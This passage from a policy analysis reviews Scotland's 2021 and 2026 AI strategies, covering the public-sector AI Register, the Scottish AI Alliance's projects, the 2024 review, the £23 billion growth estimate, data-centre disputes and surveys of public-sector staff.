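The Register had 22 entries and 110 users by the time of the 2024–25 impact report, which also recorded 8,484 website visits. A year later, the five-year report gave the figures as "20+" entries and "8,000+" visits. The Alliance may have reused old figures, but neither report shows growth in the strategy's last year.

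The Register's twenty-odd entries are very few for a whole public sector. The Morning Star's *AI adopted more rapidly in Scottish councils* reported that researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the company GoLLM had found that almost a third of Scotland's 32 councils were testing or using AI. O'Sullivan's *Using it, not trusting it* (2026) reported a later survey of 130 public-sector staff, in which three-quarters (98) used AI tools that their employer had approved. Of those 98, 94 used Microsoft Copilot. The survey is too small to represent all public servants, but it suggests that everyday use is much wider than the Register shows.

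Some of that use may have been left out deliberately. The Scottish Government said in its December 2025 reply that bodies must record AI that is "not being centrally delivered" or is still in development. A general assistant that the government supplies to all its staff seems to fall outside that rule. The 2024 announcement had promised to log every project that used AI, though there is a case for leaving out routine office software.

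The main criticism came from the technology policy writer Bruno Steel, whose *Governing AI in the legislative gap* described the Register as voluntary and said it did little to give a comprehensive picture of AI in the public sector. Steel still thought that the government, which cannot regulate the technology itself, could influence public bodies through transparency and procurement rules if it applied them consistently.

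In his letter, Lochhead calls the Register "the best overview" of where the government uses AI internally. That may be true, but it is weak praise, because the government had confirmed three months earlier that it had no other central register.

#### Was Scotland the first country to require one?

In the foreword to the five-year report, Lochhead incorrectly wrote that Scotland became "the first country in the world" to mandate an AI register for the public sector. A US executive order of December 2020 already required most federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. The Dutch government also had a national register before Scotland announced its mandate, and planned to make it compulsory from 2025, as the Scottish AI Alliance reported in 2023.

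In 2024 the Scottish Government originally claimed only that Scotland would be the first part of the UK to do this. Even that depends on the definition, because in February 2024, a month before the Scottish announcement, the UK Government said it would require its departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard is a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Scottish officials had worked with the Cabinet Office on a pilot of it.

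Scotland's announcement was broader because it covered any use of AI, but it was slower to take effect. According to the Scottish Government, the UK standard became mandatory in January 2025. Six months later, the Scottish Government still described its own Register as voluntary.

### The charter, the recourse service and the yearly reports

The public-sector AI charter was to include a way for the public to give feedback. The Alliance listed the charter in its second yearly report but described no progress on it, and neither the 2024–25 impact report nor the five-year report mentions a charter. The government appears to have dropped the idea without saying so, although the Register lets people send feedback.

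A later promise partly overlaps with this one. According to Lochhead's letter, the government committed in a November 2025 plan to developing an "ethical AI framework" for public bodies by 2026.

The advocacy and recourse service, which the government had promised only "if appropriate", also disappeared from later reports. In its first year, the Scottish AI Alliance planned a working group on the service, according to *Develop ethical and regulatory frameworks for AI in Scotland*. The second-year update, published under the same title, reported no service but said that lessons from the Register would help the Alliance decide how people could best protect their rights. The two later reports do not mention the service or explain why it was not appropriate.

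The Register is a poor substitute for an advocacy service, which could have helped people work out whether an AI system had affected them and make a complaint. The Register only lets people ask the government questions about listed systems.

A change in the Alliance's reporting made these omissions harder to notice. Its first two annual State of AI reports grouped the numbered actions into programmes and described the work on each programme, so readers could compare promises with results. The third, *State of AI Report 23-24*, is arranged by project.

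That report was the last in the series, and Campbell announced in a foreword that an annual impact report would replace it. Campbell gave no specific reason, but linked the coming years to the "renewed mission" and new objectives that followed the 2024 review. The impact report for 2024–25 has chapters on empowering people, enabling businesses, building trust and "thought leadership". It contains useful figures, but does not list the original actions or account for those that the Alliance had not completed.

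### Children, courses, panels and summits

The Alliance did its most distinctive work on inclusion, which partly made up for the lack of children's voices when the government wrote the strategy. The Alliance ran a three-year project, Exploring Children's Rights and AI, with the charity Children's Parliament and the Alan Turing Institute. More than 140 pupils in the last three years of primary school took part in workshops, online sessions and practical tasks. They studied fairness and bias, safety, and the use of AI in education, and drew up twelve "calls to action" for adults who make decisions about AI.

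The children presented their findings at the Alliance's summits in 2023 and 2024. They also made videos for other children, and the project team produced a teaching pack and a guide for people who work in AI. More than 1,200 children answered a national survey on AI and education, and the team presented the children's views to more than 2,500 adults at 28 events.

This project was a serious attempt to involve children over several years, but its effect on policy is less clear. The five-year report claims that the project "even inspired change abroad", but does not name a law, product or policy that changed. It also claims that 120,000 children "benefited" from the teaching pack, without explaining how the Alliance reached that number or what the benefit was.

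Living with AI, a free online course for people with no technical background, was the Alliance's main offer to the public. The Alliance first planned to launch it in autumn 2022, but launched it in September 2023 and relaunched it in early 2025. More than 1,500 people had enrolled individually by the 2024–25 report, and 34 per cent of learners completed the course. The Alliance compares this with an industry average of about 13 per cent.

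That is a good completion rate, but if it applies to all 1,500 individual learners, only about 500 people finished. The five-year report gives a figure of 17,000 learners, but these are people who "have access" to the course through 17 partner organisations, such as colleges and public bodies. The figure doesn't measure how many of them opened it. The Alliance published enthusiastic comments from learners but no test of what they knew before and after the course.

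The public panels took longer to deliver. The Alliance held a workshop with civil society organisations in July 2021, then commissioned a review of good practice and a set of design principles from the Democratic Society. The first People's Panel, on AI and climate, met in March 2025. A second, on health and care, followed later that year.

At the climate panel, members of the public spent a day discussing the benefits of AI and its demand for energy and water. Students from the Glasgow School of Art made installations that showed the trade-offs in concrete situations. One of the panel's main recommendations was to consider the whole system when judging AI's effect on the climate. The Alliance used the findings in a short course on the subject.

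The government's chief data officer, Tom Wilkinson, wrote in the five-year report that the panels and the children's work had "directly influenced policy", but gave no example. A year earlier, the Scottish AI Alliance had written more cautiously that its engagement work had made people better able to influence decisions "when there's political will to make that possible".

The Alliance also held three national summits, in Edinburgh in 2022 and 2024 and in Glasgow in 2023, with more than 1,000 attendees in total. Four regional summits followed in Aberdeen, Dundee, Glasgow and Inverness between June 2024 and March 2025. They attracted more than 400 people and covered local subjects, such as energy in Aberdeen and tourism in Inverness. The Alliance did not allow sales pitches or sell speaking slots, and aimed for a balance of men and women among speakers.

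For two of the regional events, the Alliance published feedback as well as attendance. Sixty per cent of attendees in Dundee and 50 per cent in Glasgow said they felt more certain about AI and its impact on society afterwards. The Alliance did not publish how many people answered, and people may feel more certain without being better informed.

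## How was the strategy reviewed, and what replaced it in 2026?

The Scottish Government had always planned to review the 2021 strategy around its halfway point. Public debate about AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 Richard Lochhead, the minister responsible for AI, asked the Scottish AI Alliance's Leadership Group what Scotland needed to know to gain the most from AI while controlling its risks. The group's initial report, *Advancing AI for Scotland*, came out in January 2024.

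### The 2024 review

Volunteers from the Leadership Group carried out the review with support from officials in the government's Digital Directorate. They covered seven themes: people and society, the public sector, business, research, leadership, skills, and technical infrastructure. They reused evidence from the strategy's development, searched the web and published research, attended conferences, and collected material from other Leadership Group members. They condensed the evidence into a discussion paper, from which they drew their observations and recommendations. Consultation was to follow.

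They concluded that the vision of trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI remained relevant and that the government should keep it. They also found that work on the strategy needed to fit better with the government's other plans, including those for digital services, innovation and the wider economy, and that relations with the UK Government needed strengthening.

The reviewers found little Scottish data on public concern about AI, and inferred that opinion in Scotland was broadly like opinion elsewhere. That was a weak basis for a strategy that depended on public trust. They recommended measuring attitudes regularly, perhaps through an "AI Trust Index". They also recommended that Scotland should:

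- involve charities, children and marginalised groups, who might know less about AI but feel its effects more
- build on the CivTech competitions to create a wider programme of AI for public services
- recruit a national network of AI Champions
- choose a few existing strengths to develop, and help ambitious AI companies find investment

The cover describes the report as an "independent review", which is hard to accept because the people who led delivery were judging their own work, with help from the government, a partner in the Alliance. They listed the Alliance's value among the highlights and saw potential to put the Alliance on "a more substantive footing". They also admitted weaknesses, such as poor coordination, and recommended that the Alliance adapt its own structure. But their recommendations do not mention the public-sector charter or the recourse service, two promises that an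 outside reviewer would have had more reason to ask about.

The reviewers expected a formal government response in spring 2024. The 2026 strategy does not mention the review, although it includes AI champions, a national engagement programme and an innovation programme for public services. It does not keep the 2021 vision as its overall aim.

### From an action plan to a new strategy

The 2025–26 Programme for Government committed ministers to making Scotland a "supplier/creator of AI" as well as a consumer. They would launch AI Scotland, a national programme run with business, universities and public agencies, and help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

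In a letter of 10 June 2025, Lochhead (2025) told the Scottish Parliament's Economy and Fair Work Committee that an AI Action Plan would follow by the end of the year, but did not mention a new strategy. Kate Forbes, by then Deputy First Minister, wrote to the committee in November to clarify the government's plans. By January the committee was expecting both a strategy and an action plan in spring 2026, when the 2021 strategy was due to end.

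The committee held its own inquiry in November 2025. Over three sessions it heard ten witnesses, half of them from companies. None represented a trade union, a privacy group or a children's organisation. The inquiry was about the economy, but the choice of witnesses limited the advice ministers received. The committee acknowledged that it had heard no specific evidence on AI's environmental effects.

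The committee's convener sent Lochhead its findings on 6 January in *Artificial Intelligence and the Scottish economy* (Johnson, 2026). The committee thought the biggest risk was inaction. Witnesses had described public-sector pilots that worked but went no further, such as an AI colonoscopy programme in NHS Highland. One explained that the government holds the money for the health service, but each of the 14 health boards must agree to any change. Two company representatives called the £1 million then available in grants "nothing".

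The committee asked the government to choose between helping businesses adapt to AI and trying to make Scotland a global centre for it. It also wanted funding over several years, a regular review of priorities, and a requirement that organisations show how they had applied an ethical framework.

Lochhead replied on 23 March, three days after the government published the new strategy. On funding, he promised only a business case for AI Scotland by March 2027, one year into the five-year strategy, and expected it to assess options for multi-year funding (Lochhead, 2026).

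The committee got more of what it wanted on reviews. The government divided the strategy into three phases, ending in 2027, 2029 and 2031, and promised an update and an evaluation after each. One witness had suggested an annual review.

On ethics, Lochhead pointed to the framework the government was developing for public bodies and to the Scottish AI Register. Other sectors "will be encouraged" to draw on them, so private companies would not have to demonstrate compliance. The letter also mentions a national procurement framework for responsible AI, which could be more effective because public bodies can make ethical safeguards a condition of a contract.

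The government's new strategy pursues both adaptation and leadership. It includes help for small firms that are starting to use AI, and it aims for world-leading research and companies worth more than $1 billion.

### How the two strategies differ

| | 2021 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Become a leader in trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI | Use AI for "responsible and inclusive growth" and to benefit every level of society |
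| Principles | OECD principles and UNICEF's guidance on children | OECD principles |
| Structure | Three tracks with 38 actions | Eight layers with 37 actions for the first phase |
| Delivery | The Scottish AI Alliance | AI Scotland |
| Money | No budget of its own | No overall budget |
| Measures of success | No numerical targets; a yearly report | 32 outcomes for 2031, without numerical targets; an evaluation after each phase |

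The layers of what the government calls the "AI Stack" are users, adoption and skills, companies and products, research and innovation, data centres and infrastructure, semiconductors, data, and regulation. For each layer, the strategy explains why change is needed, what the government will do by 2027 and what it expects by 2031.

The idea is that the layers depend on each other. For example, a Scottish company that wants to sell hospitals a tool for reading scans needs patients who trust the tool, staff who can use it, investors, researchers, computing power, chips, health data and clear rules. If one of these is missing, progress on the others may achieve little.

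The layers are useful for finding gaps but give little help with choosing priorities, which the committee had asked for. The government says that a layer's position does not reflect its importance. However, it has picked out ten key actions to complete by the end of March 2027, an improvement on 2021, when 13 actions had no deadline.

Success will still be hard to measure. The strategy reports that 30.7 per cent of Scottish businesses use AI, but sets no target for that figure in 2031. The only numerical target among the 37 actions is to hold "at least one" national event for AI companies and their supporters.

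The Scottish Government leads the AI Scotland programme with partners that include The Data Lab, ScotlandIS and the enterprise agencies, which support economic development. The programme may later become a non-profit company or an organisation that manages a business cluster. An "independent" Expert Advisory Board will evaluate its work. The board will include AI champions, business leaders and technical experts, but the strategy does not reserve places for unions or civil society. The champions will also report to the board, so some may help to judge their own work.

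Some of the same people were involved in the new strategy. Six people from business and universities guided it as a subgroup of the Scottish Technology Council. Three of them, Michael Boniface, Georgios Leontidis and Ewa Luger, are also on the Scottish AI Alliance's list of people who served on its groups.

### What survived on rights, regulation and data

The 2026 strategy keeps the five OECD principles. The Scottish Government plans to press the UK Government to put all five into law in a way that fits with the EU's AI Act. The strategy argues that Scottish firms selling to Europe must otherwise prove that they meet EU rules without a comparable legal system at home.

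The Scottish Government cannot pass such a law for the whole UK, but it has promised to report by 2027 on whether devolved areas need extra safeguards for particular sectors. Open Rights Group requested a similar sector-by-sector assessment in 2020.

The 2026 strategy mentions neither UNICEF's guidance nor the UNCRC, although the 2024 reviewers had said the guidance distinguished Scotland internationally. It presents young people mainly as learners who will need skills for a world with more AI. Public bodies still have their legal duties under the 2024 Act, but the national strategy no longer directs them to advice on what children's rights mean for an AI system.

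The Register remains, but the 37 actions do not include expanding it. The closest is a promise to work with public bodies to increase "visibility and awareness" of their use of AI. The strategy does not mention the Playbook, which Lochhead had said the government would consider as part of its action plan. For business support, it refers instead to an AI Adoption Framework that The Data Lab is developing.

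The government plans a "matchmaking" pilot to give organisations access to public-sector datasets. The strategy says that the economic and social value of public data should return to public services and the people of Scotland. That answers a complaint from the 2020 workshops in principle, but the strategy does not explain how the value would return, for example through a share of revenue or ownership of the resulting technology.

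The strategy also has a table of risks, which the 2026 plan treats briefly. The proposed answer to the misuse of personal data is to align with Scotland's Cyber Resilience Framework. Better security can keep intruders out, but it does not stop an organisation from misusing data it already holds. The government also promises to assess effects on equality, human rights and privacy as it develops its policies, which is not the same as assessing every AI system before a public body uses it.

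### Where the £23 billion came from

The figure that attracted the most attention at the launch was £23 billion. Midlothian View's *Scotland a "serious global player" in capitalising on AI economy* and ITPro's *Scottish government sets out AI plans for the next five years* both attributed it to "independent analysis". The strategy's endnotes cite a 2025 report by GC Insight, *Quantifying the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Scottish Economy*, as the source. GC Insight is outside government, but the report was commissioned by Scottish Enterprise, the public national economic development agency, which has a role in promoting AI.

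GC Insight estimated that AI could add more than £23 billion to annual GDP by 2035 "with the right investment and leadership", and a total of £140.75 billion between 2025 and 2035. ITPro described the £23 billion as what the AI sector could be worth, but the strategy presents it as AI's effect on the whole economy.

The total implies that benefits arrive fairly early, because a steady rise from zero in 2025 to £23 billion in 2035 would add up to about £127 billion, less than the forecast. Yet the strategy also says the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, expects only that productivity benefits could begin to appear within the next decade. The £23 billion is better read as an estimate of what might be possible than as a prediction of what the strategy will deliver.

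### Growth, safeguards and "for whom?"

Ministers presented the new strategy as a way to pursue growth without giving up ethics. In the foreword to the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* (2026), Forbes and Lochhead wrote that "progress and safeguards can go hand in hand". They also committed the government to Fair Work, its policy on job quality and workers' rights. FutureScot's *Artificial intelligence could add £23bn to Scotland's economy by 2035* reported that Lochhead warned at the launch that irresponsible use of AI could deepen inequality.

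At the same event, Albert King, now chief data officer at NHS National Services Scotland, argued more strongly for speed, saying that public services were "crying out for improvement" and that the NHS had to move quickly as well as carefully. The strategy cites an AI screening tool at NHS Grampian that helped to detect 12 per cent more breast cancers than standard practice, and delaying such a tool could harm patients if it is safe.

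Steph Wright and Jeremy Darot, who led the Alliance, gave a more critical account in its final report as it closed in March. They wrote that a broad mission based on values had become a programme about adoption, scale and economic potential. They called this "a reordering of priorities" rather than a rejection of ethics, and attributed it to global pressures, political cycles and the urgency of competing. They added that discussions of growth and opportunity must always include the question of who benefits.

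Darot was a government official, so the criticism came partly from inside government. Wright and Darot agreed with ministers that ambition and ethics were compatible, but they were concerned about which would come first.

The ten key actions support their account. Two deal directly with public trust or ethical use: the engagement programme and a framework for AI in health and social care. A third creates a Future Jobs Panel to study AI's effects on workers. Most of the rest concern business, investment or access to data. The 2021 strategy already included growth, with a whole track on building an "AI powerhouse", but growth has since moved from one part of the plan to its central purpose. The AI Stack diagram gives the purpose as "responsible growth", without the word "inclusive".

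The 2026 strategy only partly addresses who will benefit from AI. According to the strategy, the AI Growth Zone in North Lanarkshire, a data-centre site with more than £8 billion of private investment, is expected to create over 3,400 jobs and provide a community fund for 15 years. But the national outcomes include no measure of how the gains from AI will be shared between companies, workers and regions.

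Greenberg's analysis for the technology news site DIGIT, *Scotland's New AI Strategy*, also found little emphasis on regional differences in investment, digital literacy and effects on jobs. Greenberg pointed out that some of the strategy's proposed answers to risk had little substance. On gender inequality, for example, it says that "impacts are identified and mitigated". Greenberg also argued that ministers seemed to be following the UK's voluntary approach to regulation and leaving firms with the burden of EU compliance. This criticism is less fair, because the strategy identifies the same burden and uses it to argue for legislation.

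### Since the May 2026 election

Scotland elected a new parliament on 7 May, less than two months after the launch. By November, data centres had become the most visible dispute about AI. O'Sullivan reported that developers had proposed more than 20 large facilities. At full capacity, one of them, at Auchtertool in Fife, would use about 7.7 per cent as much electricity as Scotland generated in 2024. Ministers had told councils in August to notify them of any proposed data centre above 50 megawatts.

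The conflict was foreseeable, since Edinburgh councillors had backed a temporary ban on new data centres the night before the strategy's launch. The strategy says that AI needs a lot of energy and that "choices have to be made" about who gets it, but it also commits the government to promoting Scotland to data-centre investors.

Hannah Mary Goodlad, who entered parliament in May and became public finance minister, is working on the government's data-centre guidance. *We need to take the public with us on AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports her speech to a conference on 24 November, which followed a protest by 6,000 people in Edinburgh and opposition from trade unions. Goodlad said the public was "rightfully concerned" and that communities with data centres should benefit from them. She also blamed misinformation for some of the concern. Better communication may correct false claims, but it will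 not settle disagreement over the use of land, water and electricity.

AI Scotland's first large task is to expand the business adoption programme that began in 2025 with about £1 million. More than 500 small and medium-sized firms took part in the original programme, and over 160 received practical help, mentoring or funding to explore AI. Staff at EGG Lighting, a manufacturer that took part, cut the time spent preparing marketing material by around 60 per cent, according to a case study in the strategy.

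Many firms are adopting AI anyway. Prosper's *Milestone reached as AI use spreads across the Scottish economy* (2026) reported on a June survey of more than 300 firms by the Fraser of Allander Institute, an economic research centre. The survey found that 64 per cent had used AI in the previous three months, up from about 50 per cent one quarter earlier. These figures are not directly comparable with the strategy's 30.7 per cent, which came from a different survey. Because AI use is rising so quickly, AI Scotland will need to compare participating firms with similar ones outside the programme to show what difference the programme made.

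O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Embedding ethical and responsible AI part of new 'action plan'* that a new action plan for local government in October included ethical and responsible AI. The Scottish Government expects councils to have full policy frameworks for developing AI together by 2028.

The staff who would have to follow such policies are divided about AI. In FutureScot's November survey of 130 people working in public services, average trust in AI was 4.5 out of 10. Forty-four per cent scored it four or lower, and 42 per cent scored it six or higher. Almost nine in ten worried about AI making things up, and nearly three-quarters lacked confidence that current regulation could manage the technology responsibly.

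These figures need some caution because FutureScot is a technology publication, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer its 63 questions. The answers are more useful for showing how trust and behaviour can differ. Twenty respondents had approved AI tools but chose not to use them, and their average trust was 1.7. Of all respondents, 21 per cent used unapproved tools for work at least occasionally. Even among those who said their employer's rules were clear, almost one in five did so.
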